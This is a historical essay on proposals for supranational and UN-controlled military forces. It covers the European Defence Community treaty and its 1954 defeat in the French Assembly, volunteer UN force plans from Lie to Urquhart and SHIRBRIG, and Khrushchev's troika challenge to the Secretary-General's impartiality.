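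The plan treated France and Germany differently. States that already had armies would keep control of any troops they did not contribute, so France would have had a national army as well as a share in the European one. Germany had no army, so all its soldiers would have served in the European army from the start. In the negotiations that opened in Paris in February 1951, the Germans removed much of this inequality. The historian Mourlon-Druol notes that France accepted a German defence ministry and a group of commissioners instead of a single commissioner, who would very probably have been French.

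### What the treaty created

The treaty, translated in the U.S. Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952), put a nine-member Commissariat in charge of the army. No more than two members could come from one country, and none could take instructions from any government. They would decide by majority vote, and would organise and train the troops, place arms contracts and license weapons production. A Council of Ministers, with one minister from each state, would keep their work in line with national policies.

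The Council's voting rules varied with the subject, and on the most sensitive ones any government could block a decision.

| Decision | Who would take it | Could France block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the budget and each state's share | Council, unanimously | Yes |
| Division of the budget among uses | Council, by two-thirds | No |
| General directives to the Commissariat | Council, unanimously | Yes |
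| Length of military service | Council, unanimously | Yes |
| Appointment of generals to command mixed forces | Commissariat, with the Council's unanimous consent | Yes |
| Stationing of troops in a country that objects | Commissariat, if two-thirds of the Council supports it | No |
| Mobilisation | Member states | Yes, for its own forces |

A simple majority was enough on ordinary questions. If the six states split three to three, the side that contributed more money and men could win. For the first years, the treaty gave France, Germany and Italy three points each for their contributions, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A side needed nine of the fourteen points to break a tie, so only the three large countries voting together could do it.

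By 1952 the "smallest possible unit" had grown into a national formation of about 13,000 men, roughly a division. Army corps would combine formations from different countries under mixed headquarters, and the national formations would depend on these higher levels for most of their supplies. Under the Article 43 scheme, by contrast, each country supplied its own contingent. A government that recalled its division from the European army would have got back trained soldiers, but they could not have fought for long without the supply services they had left behind.

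The treaty was weaker against a government that disobeyed it. The Commissariat would ask the government to explain itself and, if the dispute lasted another month, either side could take the dispute to the Community's court. The court could fine a company up to fifty times the value of weapons it had made without a licence, but the treaty set no penalty for a member state and did not provide for using the army against one.

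NATO's supreme commander, who has always been an American, would have had the European forces at his disposal once they were ready, and full powers over them in war. The six could therefore merge their armies without first creating a European government to direct them in battle, though they asked the Community's assembly to study a federal structure for later.

France could keep national forces for its colonies, units at home to relieve them, and warships to protect the sea routes. All members could also keep police, guards for the head of state, and troops for duties in Berlin, Austria or the United Nations. In a serious colonial emergency, France could take back part of its European contingent, but only if NATO's commander agreed. These rules applied equally to every member, but Germany had no colonies, so in practice France would still have had a national army and Germany would not.

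### Four ratifications and two delays

All six states had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. The West German lower house approved it on 19 March 1953 and the upper house on 15 May. The Dutch lower house followed in July and the Belgian one in November. According to a chronology from CVCE, a European history archive in Luxembourg, the Belgian Senate began its debate only in March 1954. Luxembourg's parliament approved the treaty on 7 April.

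According to CVCE, the bitter division in France persuaded Italy to delay its vote until France had voted. Fabbrini (2024), in *European Defense Integration after Trump's Re-Election*, adds that the Italian government hoped to trade its consent for concessions over Trieste, a city Yugoslavia also claimed. The two motives are compatible, since a government hoping for concessions had no reason to vote before France did.

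In France, Antoine Pinay's government signed the treaty, but neither it nor the next two governments brought it to a vote. On 9 June 1954 the Assembly's foreign affairs committee advised rejection by 24 votes to 18. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *French Commission Votes Against E.D.C. Plan*, six Socialists, led by former defence minister Jules Moch, defied their party to vote against the treaty. Joseph Laniel's government fell that month over the war in Indochina, and Pierre Mendès France replaced him.

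Mendès France ended the Indochina War in July. In August he went to Brussels to ask the other five governments for changes that would make the European Defence Community less supranational, and they refused. CVCE recounts that he then declined to make ratification a vote of confidence in his government and left the decision to the deputies.

### The vote of 30 August 1954

Supporters of the treaty expected to lose and tried to gain time. On the morning of 30 August one of them, Alfred Chupin, revived a motion to suspend the debate while Mendès France went back to negotiate. An opponent, Adolphe Aumeran, responded with a *question préalable*, a motion to end the debate. Under the Assembly's rules Aumeran's motion took priority, so the Assembly voted on it first and, by passing it, rejected the treaty.

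CVCE's *Débats de l'Assemblée nationale du 30 août 1954* (1954), the official record, gives the vote as 319 to 264 for rejection. Mendès France and his ministers abstained. Opponents of the treaty sang the Marseillaise, and former premier Paul Reynaud protested that a French parliament had never before rejected a treaty without hearing its author or its signatory.

The vote split several parties. The figures below come from Time's *The Assassination*.

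| Group | Votes against the treaty |
|---|---|
| Communists | All 99 |
| Gaullists | All but 6 of 73 |
| Socialists | 53 of 105 |
| Radicals, the party of Mendès France | 34 of 76 |
| UDSR, Pleven's small centre party | 10 of 24 |
| MRP, Robert Schuman's Christian Democrats | 2, with 86 in favour |

The other 54 or so votes came from conservatives and smaller groups. Without the Communists, the motion would have failed by 264 to 220. It would also have failed if 28 of the Socialist rebels had followed their party. But the motion's failure would only have kept the debate open. Defenders of Mendès France claimed that the majority against the treaty would have grown to about 115 on a final vote, enough to defeat it without the Communists.

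### Why the Assembly refused

The Spectator's *Mendès-France Still There* (1954) counted half a dozen incompatible points of view among opponents of the merged army. The Communists objected to an army aimed at the Soviet Union, the Gaullists to losing the French army, and many Socialists to having any German soldiers.

Édouard Herriot, an 82-year-old former prime minister, combined most of these objections in the main speech against the treaty. He complained that it would cut the French army in two, that the president would no longer appoint the generals, and that a quarter of military spending would escape parliament's control. Deputies in the centre shouted that some of this was false. A French minister could have vetoed the budget, the length of service and the choice of senior commanders. But the minister would have held that veto in the Council, and parliament stood to lose its own control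 over the army.

He found the rule against commissioners taking instructions from national governments "monstrous and ridiculous". He said that no true Frenchman would represent his country on such terms, and that the rule would reward commissioners who secretly broke it. Those who obeyed it, he said, would be superhuman beings or "robots". The treaty's supporters regarded the commissioners' independence as its main strength, because it would stop any one country, including Germany, from running the army.

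Herriot said that Britain's absence alone would have made him vote against the treaty. Britain had promised the Community military help but would not join it, and French deputies had made closer British involvement a condition of ratification. According to Finabel (2026), the French feared that without Britain, France would be locked into an organisation that Germany dominated.

The Soviet threat also seemed less urgent than in 1950. Stalin died in March 1953, and the fighting in Korea stopped in July. Mourlon-Druol gives this as one reason German rearmament had become harder for the French to accept. It explains the timing of the rejection better than it explains the objections, since many deputies had disliked German rearmament even when they most feared the Soviet Union. The election of June 1951 had also weakened the Christian Democrats and brought in a large group of Gaullists.

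The war in Indochina kept many of France's professional soldiers in Asia, which increased the fear that Germans would outnumber the French in the European army. Ortega Klein (2021) argues in *El manto de Penelope* that France was the only country divided at once by the Cold War, the loss of its colonies and supranational integration. However, the war had ended by the time of the vote, so it explains the delay better than the rejection.

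Many supporters blamed the treaty's defeat on the delay. Time magazine wrote that Mendès France might have won in August if he had used his popularity for the treaty. An earlier vote, when the Soviet threat seemed greater, might also have gone better. But governments had postponed the vote because their coalitions disagreed about the treaty, so opposition to it helped cause the delay, which then allowed that opposition to grow.

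### The Coal and Steel Community and NATO

The same six states had already accepted a supranational authority for coal and steel. Their Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952 with a High Authority independent of governments. The defence treaty adopted the Community's court and most of its assembly. Pleven had wanted people to get used to the coal and steel arrangement before he raised the "extremely delicate" subject of defence, but he thought world events left him no choice.

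Governments could pool coal and steel at much less risk than armies. The failure of the Coal and Steel Community would have caused its members economic problems but left them with their armies. If the EDC had broken up in a crisis, however, France would have had to rebuild its defences in Europe while facing the danger the EDC was meant to meet.

Within weeks of the vote in Paris, the allies found another way to arm West Germany. In October 1954 they agreed to admit it to NATO and to the Western European Union, a looser organisation that included Britain. West Germany would have its own army and defence ministry, which the Pleven Plan had set out to prevent. In return it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its soil, and Britain promised to keep troops on the Continent.

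In December the same French Assembly accepted German membership of NATO by 289 votes to 251, according to Time's *Reluctant Yes*. Fear of German soldiers therefore cannot fully explain the August vote. Under the new arrangement France kept its whole army and had Britain as a partner, which suggests that both mattered a great deal. But the two votes are not fully comparable, because Mendès France staked his government on the December vote, and deputies knew that a second refusal might leave France isolated while its allies armed Germany anyway. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955.

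The EDC had several advantages over earlier plans for an international force. Its members were allies facing a common enemy, the United States was pressing them to go ahead, and the Soviet Union had no vote. They had also agreed on details that the Military Staff Committee could not settle, including the size of units, command and funding. Yet one parliament could still stop the scheme. A peace force meant to restrain rivals would need the consent of parliaments in countries with much less reason to trust one another.

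### Attempts to revive the treaty

In late 2024, after Donald Trump's re-election raised doubts about American protection, Federico Fabbrini, a professor of European law, proposed bringing the treaty into force. He argued that only France and Italy still had to ratify it, because the other four signatories had approved it and never withdrawn. Changing the European Union's own treaties would require the agreement of all 27 members. ALCIDE (2025), a group of academics and policymakers, took up the proposal.

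In Verfassungsblog's *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (2026), the lawyer Robert Schütze called reviving the treaty "a legal fantasy". Under the law of treaties, a later agreement among the same parties on the same subject can end an earlier one, and he argues that the Western European Union agreement did this in 1954. He adds that much of the old treaty conflicts with present EU law. Reviving it would also put the army under NATO's commander, which seems inconsistent with the aim of becoming less dependent on the United States.

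Fabbrini and Franz Mayer replied in Verfassungsblog (2026) that France had only postponed ratification in 1954 and had not technically rejected the treaty. The official record contradicts this, since the Assembly's president announced after the vote that the bill was rejected. Fabbrini makes a better argument in his original paper, that a vote under the Fourth Republic does not prevent the parliament of the Fifth from voting again.

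The proposal has advanced furthest in Italy. Mauro Del Barba, a member of a small centrist party, introduced a ratification bill in the Chamber of Deputies in April 2025, and by May 2026 the Senate also had one. Il Sole 24 Ore's *That boost needed by the European Defence Community* said that the government should be the first to state its position. By the summer of 2026 neither house had approved a bill. Even if both did, the treaty would need a vote in Paris, and Fabbrini acknowledged that France had taken no step to revive it.

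## A volunteer force recruited by the United Nations

Governments can recall troops they have lent to the United Nations, or decline to send troops they have promised. From 1948 onwards, UN officials and outside experts proposed avoiding this problem by having the UN hire its own soldiers. Recruits would sign contracts with the UN as individuals and take orders from its commanders, much as foreigners in the French Foreign Legion serve France. Most of these plans called for a force of a few thousand people that could reach a crisis while governments were still deciding what to send. Such a force was not expected to fight a strong national army.

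### Trygve Lie's UN Guard

Lie first raised the idea over lunch with George Marshall on 25 May 1948, ten days after the start of the first Arab-Israeli war. He had in mind between 1,000 and 5,000 men, mostly from smaller countries, at a cost of six to eight million dollars. According to *Creation of a United Nations Security Guard*, by the United States Mission to the United Nations, the men would escort UN missions, guard polling stations and perhaps carry out a Security Council decision to prevent a local breach of the peace. That last task would have made the Guard a small enforcement force. American officials were willing to support 300 to 500 lightly armed guards, as long as the plan was entirely separate from Article 43.

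In June, Lie sent fifty guards from UN headquarters to Palestine, mainly to supervise the truce on the supply route from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem (United Nations, *Fifty U.N. Guards to Go to Palestine*, 1948). In September, Jewish extremists killed the UN mediator there, Count Folke Bernadotte. Eleven days later, Lie submitted his formal proposal, which he had already scaled back considerably.

The proposal, in a United Nations (1948) report to the General Assembly, was for 300 permanent guards and 500 reservists who would live at home until called, at a cost of up to $4 million. They could carry rifles and light automatic weapons for emergencies, but could not arrest anyone or put down a revolt, and would enter a country only with its government's consent. Lie accepted that the Charter ruled out using them for military enforcement.

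Governments still objected. One Soviet argument was that the Guard might cost more than the UN's whole annual budget (Herro 2018), but the force Lie now proposed would have cost far less than the UN's 1950 budget of almost $50 million. The American representative complained that the plan "did encroach somewhat on the military theme" (quoted in Johnstone). In April 1949 the Assembly sent the plan to a special committee for study.

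Lie then proposed a Field Service of up to 300 people, normally unarmed, to drive vehicles, operate radios and guard premises. The Assembly approved it on 22 November by 46 votes to 5 (United Nations voting record, 1949). It received $337,000 for its first year (United Nations, *UN General Assembly Resolutions*, 1949).

### Hammarskjöld's case for improvised forces

The peacekeeping force that the UN sent to Egypt in 1956 revived interest in a permanent one. In July 1958 a British member of parliament asked whether the government would propose an individually recruited UN force and offer it a base in a colony. Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, replied that he hoped something permanent would develop, but wanted to see a forthcoming study by Dag Hammarskjöld, Lie's successor (Hansard, 1958).

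In his study for the United Nations, Hammarskjöld advised against even a small standing force. He compared three recent operations in the Middle East. In Egypt, the UN had placed soldiers between two armies that had accepted a ceasefire, and men with little experience could do the job under good officers. In Lebanon, it had needed observers, most of them officers, with many more aircraft and vehicles per man. In Jordan, it had needed at most a few carefully chosen officers. A force designed for Egypt would have been of no practical use in Lebanon or Jordan. He therefore wanted governments to agree on principles beforehand and the UN to assemble each force once it knew what the crisis required.

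One principle was that UN soldiers could defend themselves but never use force first. Another was that only the General Assembly or the Security Council could decide to send them. Hammarskjöld also kept out troops from the five permanent members and from countries with a special interest in the conflict. He thought it too early even to appoint a few military experts at headquarters to keep track of what governments might offer.

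This is a good argument against keeping one kind of unit ready for every crisis, but it is less relevant to the need for speed. Hammarskjöld himself recalled that in 1956 his staff had worked under heavy pressure, with a considerable risk of mistakes. His method also assumed that governments would volunteer troops when asked, as they had for Egypt, where the fighting had stopped and the danger was small.

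The press did not always follow the distinction. Despite its headline, JTA's *Hammarskjold Submits Plan for Creation of Permanent U.N. Peace Force* explained that no force would exist until the UN needed one. On 5 November Hammarskjöld told an Assembly committee that it did not need to act. The United Nations record shows that nobody else asked to speak on the study, and the meeting ended after fifteen minutes.

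### Urquhart's proposal and the replies

Brian Urquhart, a former UN under-secretary-general who had worked on peacekeeping for decades, had long opposed a standing UN force, but the failures in Bosnia, Angola and Cambodia changed his mind. In June 1993 he proposed in The New York Review of Books that the UN recruit about 5,000 light infantry to fight militias early in a conflict, before the violence spread. The Security Council would have exclusive authority over the force, and the Secretary-General would direct it from day to day. Member states would provide air and naval support if needed.

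Training such a force would take years, so Urquhart suggested starting with volunteers from national armies, who would serve the UN for a limited time if their governments agreed. This would have been quicker, but governments could have refused.

Urquhart's main argument was that governments would not risk their soldiers' lives in a distant civil war that did not threaten their own security, but volunteers would have accepted the risk themselves. Kaysen and Rathjens, in *The case for a UN force*, later called this the greatest advantage of a volunteer force. They pointed to France, which relied heavily on its Foreign Legion and intervened more readily than other rich countries. But France also had strong interests in Africa, so the Legion is only part of the explanation.

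The New York Review of Books published ten replies. Gareth Evans, the Australian foreign minister, wrote that 5,000 soldiers in the field would normally need another 15,000 in support, and that up to half of the core force would be unavailable much of the time because units must rest and train. He put the cost at well over $1 billion a year, compared with Urquhart's estimate of $380 million. He also doubted that 5,000 soldiers could have changed much in Somalia, where an American-led coalition had needed tens of thousands, or in Cambodia, where 16,000 were serving in a peacekeeping mission that did no enforcement. Anthony Parsons, a former British ambassador to the UN, supported Urquhart but thought 10,000 soldiers would be better.

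Field Marshal Lord Carver, a retired head of the British armed forces, warned that a UN force that arrived early might strengthen the weaker side and discourage it from making terms. Urquhart hoped that using force early would make a settlement easier. Which of them was right probably would have depended on the war.

The harshest military criticism came from Robert Oakley, a former American envoy to Somalia. He thought that no responsible commander would accept strategy from a committee and tactical orders from a distant headquarters, and that individuals from many countries would need years of hard training to fight as a unit. He preferred a standing force of the same size, with countries taking turns to supply national battalions. Parsons replied in effect that the Foreign Legion and the Gurkhas, Nepalese soldiers who serve in the British army, fight well out of loyalty to their regiment.

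National contingents have command problems too. Kaysen and Rathjens recount that some units in Somalia failed to obey the UN's field commanders because their own governments had sent conflicting instructions. UN volunteers would not have had a national government to consult, but their commander could still have received vague or late orders from UN headquarters in New York. Hiring soldiers directly would therefore have addressed only part of Oakley's complaint.

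Olusegun Obasanjo, a former head of state of Nigeria, worried that the entire army of some poor countries might volunteer to escape conditions at home, while a rich country whose participation mattered might provide nobody. Urquhart had expected far more applicants than the UN could use. He was probably right, but a large number of applicants would not have guaranteed a balanced force.

Urquhart conceded to Oakley that a force of individual volunteers might take a very long time to create. In a later interview cited by Johnstone, he said he had never considered the idea practical. He had wanted to show that governments had reached the limit of what they would risk in other people's wars.

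### Standby promises and Rwanda

As an alternative to a volunteer force, the UN set up standby arrangements under which governments told it which units they might provide and how quickly. Each government kept the right to refuse a particular mission. The system had barely started when the genocide in Rwanda tested it.

The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when the killing began in April 1994. Later that month the Security Council voted to reduce them to about 300. In May it reversed itself and authorised 5,500. Johnstone reports that all nineteen governments then in the standby system refused to send troops. Clough noted at the time, in *The U.N. Must Abandon Its New Military Role*, that Boutros Boutros-Ghali had publicly denounced the refusals. The new force was still below its authorised strength in August, after the genocide had ended and about 800,000 people had died.

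After the Rwandan genocide, the militias responsible controlled the refugee camps in neighbouring Zaire. The UN asked sixty countries for a total of 5,000 troops to make the camps safe, and all sixty declined. Governments nevertheless kept adding units to the UN's standby list. By April 1999, according to a news report summarised in Global Policy Forum's *UN Standing Force*, 81 states had pledged up to 104,000 people.

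Rwanda is the best case for a volunteer force, because troops that already belonged to the UN could have left for Rwanda as soon as the Council authorised them in May. That would have saved many lives, though the killers had already murdered a large share of the victims by then. To save most of the victims, the Council would have had to send the force in April, when it was voting to withdraw. Kaysen and Rathjens think the Council might well have voted differently if volunteers had been available. That is possible, since the fear of more casualties after Somalia strongly influenced governments. But the American government was also wary of expensive new UN missions, and the volunteers would have needed American aircraft to get there.

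### The studies of 1995 and SHIRBRIG

The Dutch and Canadian governments drew different conclusions from Rwanda. The Dutch foreign minister, Hans van Mierlo, asked the General Assembly in September 1994 to consider a permanent brigade. A Dutch study the next year proposed a force of 2,000 to 5,000 UN volunteers. The larger size would cost about $300 million a year. Canada's study, *Towards a Rapid Reaction Capability for the United Nations*, recommended a small permanent headquarters that could plan missions and take command of national units at short notice, and left a volunteer force for the distant future. Governments found the Canadian approach much easier to accept because the troops would stay at home under national command until needed.

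Denmark and six other countries agreed in December 1996 to form the Standby High-Readiness Brigade, or SHIRBRIG. It had a permanent planning staff near Copenhagen and was meant to have 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers ready to leave within 30 days, for missions of up to six months. When the UN made a request, each member government decided separately whether to take part, and some needed their parliament's approval. The planners expected refusals, so they gathered pledges for more units than the brigade required.

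SHIRBRIG deployed as planned only once. In November 2000 its headquarters went to Ethiopia and Eritrea, with Dutch and Canadian infantry, to monitor the end of their border war. Both governments had agreed to stop fighting and had accepted the mission. Afterwards SHIRBRIG sent mainly staff officers, who helped set up UN headquarters in Liberia in 2003 and in Sudan in 2004 and 2005. It also helped African organisations with planning.

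SHIRBRIG's members closed it in June 2009. By then many had troops in Afghanistan and several were also contributing to the European Union's new battlegroups, so they had few soldiers left to promise. Most of the remaining demand was for missions in Africa that they did not want to join. SHIRBRIG had shown that officers who plan together beforehand can start a mission faster, but it had no way to get unwilling members to take part.

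### Larger designs and their cost

In *Vital Force* (1995), Conetta and Knight blamed slow UN deployments mostly on member states and partly on UN staff. They proposed a UN legion of four brigades to work alongside national contingents. To decide its size, they counted the troops that UN commanders had requested for six operations between 1992 and 1994. Kaysen and Rathjens judged this legion too expensive for governments to accept and suggested a smaller one that could handle two missions at once. After six months at most, the UN would review each mission and either replace the volunteers with national troops or leave.

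Another plan, the UN Emergency Peace Service, appeared in 2006 with Urquhart's support. It would have combined soldiers, police and civilians, including medical staff. Lee reported in *At the UN, a Commando Unit to Quickly Stop Genocide is Proposed* that 12,000 soldiers would be ready to leave within 48 hours. The Canadian researcher Peter Langille published a revised version of the plan in 2015. The figures below are not adjusted for inflation.

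| Proposal | Total strength | Able to stay in the field | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urquhart, 1993 | 5,000 | Perhaps half, in Evans's view | $380 million |
| Conetta and Knight, 1995 | 43,750 | 15,000 | $3.5 billion |
| Kaysen and Rathjens | 15,000 | About 5,500 | $1.25–1.5 billion |
| Emergency Peace Service, 2006 | 12,000 | Not given | $900 million, after $2 billion to start |
| Emergency Peace Service, Langille's version of 2015 | 13,500 | Not given | $1.5 billion, plus $1.2 billion for field operations, after $3 billion to start |

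The second and third plans support Evans's objection about idle troops. Each needed almost three people on the payroll for every one it could keep in the field, at a cost of well over $200,000 a year per person in the field. Supporters replied that the volunteers would replace some peacekeepers the UN already paid for, and that arriving early is cheaper than arriving late. Oakley's own figures support the argument for arriving early, since five months in Somalia had cost the United States over $1 billion. But the saving depends on the early force succeeding, and nobody has been able to test whether it would.

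Cost does not explain the refusals very well. World military spending in 2001 was about $835 billion, and even the legion of four brigades would have cost less than 0.5 per cent of that. Urquhart later wrote in The New York Review of Books that governments widely saw a UN volunteer force, apart from its expense, as "a harbinger of interventionism and supranationalism". In the United States, Congressman Jim McGovern introduced a bill in 2000 calling for a volunteer UN police and security force. Senator Jesse Helms objected that it would infringe on sovereignty and might draw Americans into regional wars, and the bill did not become law.

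Herro also blames the Emergency Peace Service's campaigners, who coordinated their work badly, drew on too few parts of the world and found no government or UN body to sponsor the plan. Even the atrocities in Darfur, which should have helped their case, brought the plan little press attention. A 2007 survey did find support for a standing UN peacekeeping force in 12 of the 14 populations asked, though. Better organisation might have got the plan a hearing at the UN, but the plan would still have had to overcome the objections Urquhart described.

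### The Security Council's decision

Kaysen and Rathjens observe that Council members "in effect vote twice" on a mission, first on the resolution and then on whether to provide troops, equipment and money. A volunteer force would remove most of this second decision. The UN would still depend mainly on the United States to move the force, because it could not afford its own long-range transport aircraft, and it would still need national troops to take over if a mission lasted.

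The first vote would not change, and any permanent member could still veto a mission. Urquhart offered this as reassurance to governments that feared a supranational army. Dick Leurdijk, who had worked on the Dutch study, saw it as the weakness of the whole idea. In a remark quoted by Herro, he said it "just takes us full circle, back to the question of national interests". McGeorge Bundy, a former American official, wrote in reply to Urquhart that the basic trouble in Bosnia was the lack of decisions more than the lack of early troops.

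A ready force might have made the Council more willing to act, since its members could no longer use a lack of soldiers as an excuse. Sadruddin Aga Khan, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, thought governments opposed the force because they feared having to use it in conflicts they preferred to ignore. Poorer countries feared that the Council would use it too readily, and against them, so neither group had much reason to vote for it.

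### Johnstone's protection teams and the budget crisis

Johnstone believes the world is not ready for a standing UN force of even 5,000. He has instead proposed an International Standing Civilian Protection Service of about 2,400 people in 20 teams. Each team would have mediators, human rights specialists, police, two small special forces units and two helicopters. (Johnstone gives a team about 120 members, but the parts he lists add up to 140.) The teams would train together at six to ten bases around the world, and the UN could send up to ten of them to one country. They would patrol, negotiate local disputes, help communities warn of attacks and use force to protect people when necessary.

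The teams would usually reinforce a UN mission already in the country, so how quickly they arrived would matter only where the UN had permission to work. Johnstone cites Sudan, where a small civilian mission took over the protection of civilians from a large peacekeeping force at the end of 2020. War broke out in April 2023, and later that year the Sudanese government demanded that the mission leave. The Council closed it. Protection teams attached to that mission would presumably have had to leave too.

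The UN's finances have since become a more immediate obstacle. A standing force needs money every year, even when there is no crisis, so Kaysen and Rathjens wanted its cost included in the UN's regular budget. In October 2025 UN officials announced that they would send home about a quarter of the peacekeepers in nine missions because of a cash shortage caused largely by unpaid American contributions.

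The Security Council has continued to authorise forces of the kind Urquhart had in mind. In September 2025 it approved a force of up to 5,550 people to fight the gangs that controlled most of Haiti's capital, again relying on governments to volunteer the soldiers and police. The Kenyan-led mission that this force was to replace was meant to have 2,500 people but had received about 1,000.

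## The Soviet claim that no official can be impartial

A UN force takes its daily orders from an official, whether governments lend the soldiers or the UN hires them. In 1960 the Soviet government argued that no single official could give such orders impartially. It drew this conclusion from the UN operation in the Congo, which Dag Hammarskjöld directed as Secretary-General.

### The UN operation in the Congo

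The Congo became independent of Belgium on 30 June 1960. Within days its army mutinied, Belgian troops intervened without the new government's consent, and the mining province of Katanga seceded with Belgian support. The government asked the UN for help. On the night of 13 July the Security Council passed a one-paragraph mandate authorising Hammarskjöld to give the government military assistance until its own forces could do their job. The American and Soviet delegates both voted in favour.

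Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister, expected the UN troops to end the secession. Hammarskjöld refused to use them in what he regarded as an internal conflict, so Lumumba accepted Soviet aircraft and lorries to move his own soldiers. On 5 September President Joseph Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba, who dismissed Kasavubu in return. Andrew Cordier, an American temporarily running the UN mission, closed the main airports to all but UN flights and shut down the radio station in the capital, saying he wanted to prevent a civil war. His orders applied to both men but hurt Lumumba more, because he could no longer fly in loyal troops, while Kasavubu could still broadcast from Brazzaville, across the border. Nine days later Colonel Joseph Mobutu seized power, and he soon expelled the Soviet diplomats.

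The Soviet government had other grounds for suspicion. Several of Hammarskjöld's closest advisers on the Congo were Americans. On 20 September the General Assembly endorsed his conduct by 70 votes to none, with the Soviet bloc abstaining, and Soviet diplomats saw this as one more Western majority. The operation's later history fits the charge of bias less well. UN troops fought Katanga's forces and ended the secession, though only in January 1963, two years after Lumumba's death.

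### Khrushchev's three secretaries

In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 1960, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accused UN troops in the Congo of seizing the airfields and radio station and paralysing the lawful government (United Nations, 1960). He complained that between meetings the Secretary-General "alone interprets and executes" the decisions of the Council and the Assembly. He proposed abolishing the office and putting three people in charge, representing the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutralist countries. Diplomats called the plan the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses abreast.

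Khrushchev did not say in the speech how the three would reach decisions. But he promised that the executive would never work to the detriment of any group, and majority voting could not guarantee that, because two members could outvote the third. When Soviet diplomats applied the idea elsewhere, they required all three to agree.

He also connected the plan with disarmament. He said that an international force could be useful once states had disarmed, but that events in the Congo had made his government wary. In 1962 it proposed a three-sided command for such a force.

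He complained that Western countries used the office for their own ends by nominating someone acceptable to them. That was only half true, since the Soviet Union could veto any candidate and had accepted Hammarskjöld twice. But when it vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie in 1950, the Assembly extended his first term by three years. Moscow also had no legal way to remove a Secretary-General who turned against it. In February 1961, after the news of Lumumba's murder in Katanga, the Soviet government announced that it would no longer recognise Hammarskjöld.

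On 10 April Khrushchev received Walter Lippmann, the columnist who had criticised Baruch's veto clause in 1946. The interview became famous for Khrushchev's remark that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men", which Hammarskjöld (1961) quotes in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. Lippmann inferred that Moscow now considered the British ideal of the impartial civil servant a fiction in international affairs.

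### A three-man board for the test ban

American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva since 1958. They had agreed that a single administrator would run the control system from day to day, under a commission of governments. The West was offering each of the two blocs four seats on that commission, with three for other countries. On 21 March 1961 the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, asked to replace the administrator with a council of three. The U.S. State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* reports that the council could have acted only if all three members agreed.

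The Americans were unsure why he had done it. In *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, their negotiator, Arthur Dean, listed five possible motives. The Soviets might have wanted to provoke the United States into breaking off the talks, or to extract concessions on the number of inspections. They might have wanted to merge the talks with the negotiations on general disarmament, or to avoid setting a precedent for those negotiations. Or they might just have felt uncomfortable accepting one administrator in Geneva while attacking another in New York.

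In June Khrushchev met President Kennedy in Vienna and asked to merge the test-ban talks with the disarmament talks. He insisted on the troika and said that the Congo had confirmed the need for it. According to a memorandum of Kennedy's briefing to congressional leaders, Khrushchev also said that there was no such thing as a neutral person and that control under those conditions was a form of espionage. Kennedy concluded that the Soviets had lost interest in a test ban. If he was right, the troika was partly a convenient way to block an agreement, though Khrushchev could also have believed in it.

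Instruments in several countries might detect a tremor in Soviet Central Asia that could be an earthquake or an underground explosion. Under the earlier arrangement, a single administrator would compare the readings with criteria in the treaty and organise an inspection if they were suspicious enough. Under a council of three administrators, the Soviet member could dispute the readings, the composition of the team or its equipment, and the work would stop until he was satisfied. A Soviet memorandum reported in *Meeting On Germany Sought By Russia* offered three inspections a year in each of the three countries and defended the council as a way to stop either side gaining an advantage. These inspections would have been of little use if one member of the council could hold them up.

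The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Two years later the three governments banned tests everywhere except underground, where explosions were hardest to tell from earthquakes. Each relied on its own instruments to check the others, so they needed no administrator.

### The argument and Hammarskjöld's reply

Khrushchev never set out his case as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

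1. The world consists of three groups of states with conflicting interests.
2. A country can stay out of the conflict between the blocs, but every person has sympathies in it.
3. An official who carries out a vague decision has to make political choices that the decision does not settle.
4. In making those choices, the official will follow his sympathies.
5. A single official will therefore favour one group over the others.
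6. The administration can be fair only if each group has a representative in it who can block its actions.

Hammarskjöld answered in the Oxford lecture on 30 May 1961. He conceded most of the second premise and all of the third. Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, could avoid political choices because he acted only as an administrator and never addressed the League's Assembly. The UN Charter gives the Secretary-General a larger role. Article 99 lets him bring threats to peace before the Security Council, and Article 98 lets the Council and the Assembly give him other tasks. In the Congo, they had told him to help the central government, which then split in two, with different member states backing each half. He could not get clearer instructions because the members disagreed. Doing nothing would have meant abandoning a decision the Council had properly taken.

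He rejected the fourth premise. An international official may have ideals and dislikes, he said, but must recognize them and keep them from influencing his actions, as a judge does. At a press conference two weeks later, he said that there might be no neutral man but there could be "neutral action by the right kind of man".

Hammarskjöld relied on rules and oversight as well as character. Article 100 of the Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and he had taken an oath of office in 1953. The Charter's principles and earlier UN decisions narrowed his choices. He reported to the Council and the Assembly, which could correct him, and he consulted committees of governments with different views, including one on the Congo.

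He also said that governments other than the Soviet Union had put pressure on UN staff. In 1952 and 1953 American authorities had publicly investigated the loyalty of Americans in the Secretariat. The UN had refused to dismiss people merely because their government suspected them.

Much of this would not have reassured Moscow. The Council could correct Hammarskjöld only if its permanent members agreed, and the Assembly's majority usually sided with the United States. These checks therefore worked least well in a dispute between the blocs. The Soviet government also could not observe how strictly he examined his own conscience.

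Khrushchev's argument has a larger gap between its fifth and sixth steps. Even if every official is partial, a veto for each group is only one possible remedy. Others include majority voting among several officials, narrower instructions and appeal to a court.

### A veto inside the administration

Robert Menzies, in *Statement by the Prime Minister*, told Australians that each member of the test-ban triumvirate would have a veto, and called this the same principle the Soviet Union had proposed for the UN. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, predicted in the memorandum in the U.S. State Department airgram that applying the principle to general disarmament would make the controls unreliable.

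A permanent member can veto a resolution before the Council adopts it. The critics had a good point that the troika would also let that member vote for a resolution and then stop the administration from carrying it out, on any day and over any detail. A UN commander who needed to move a battalion could have had to wait for three secretaries to agree.

The plan would not even have given Khrushchev what he wanted in the Congo. He accused Hammarskjöld of doing too little against Katanga, but a Western secretary could have vetoed any move against it, and deadlock would have helped Katanga because it had already seceded.

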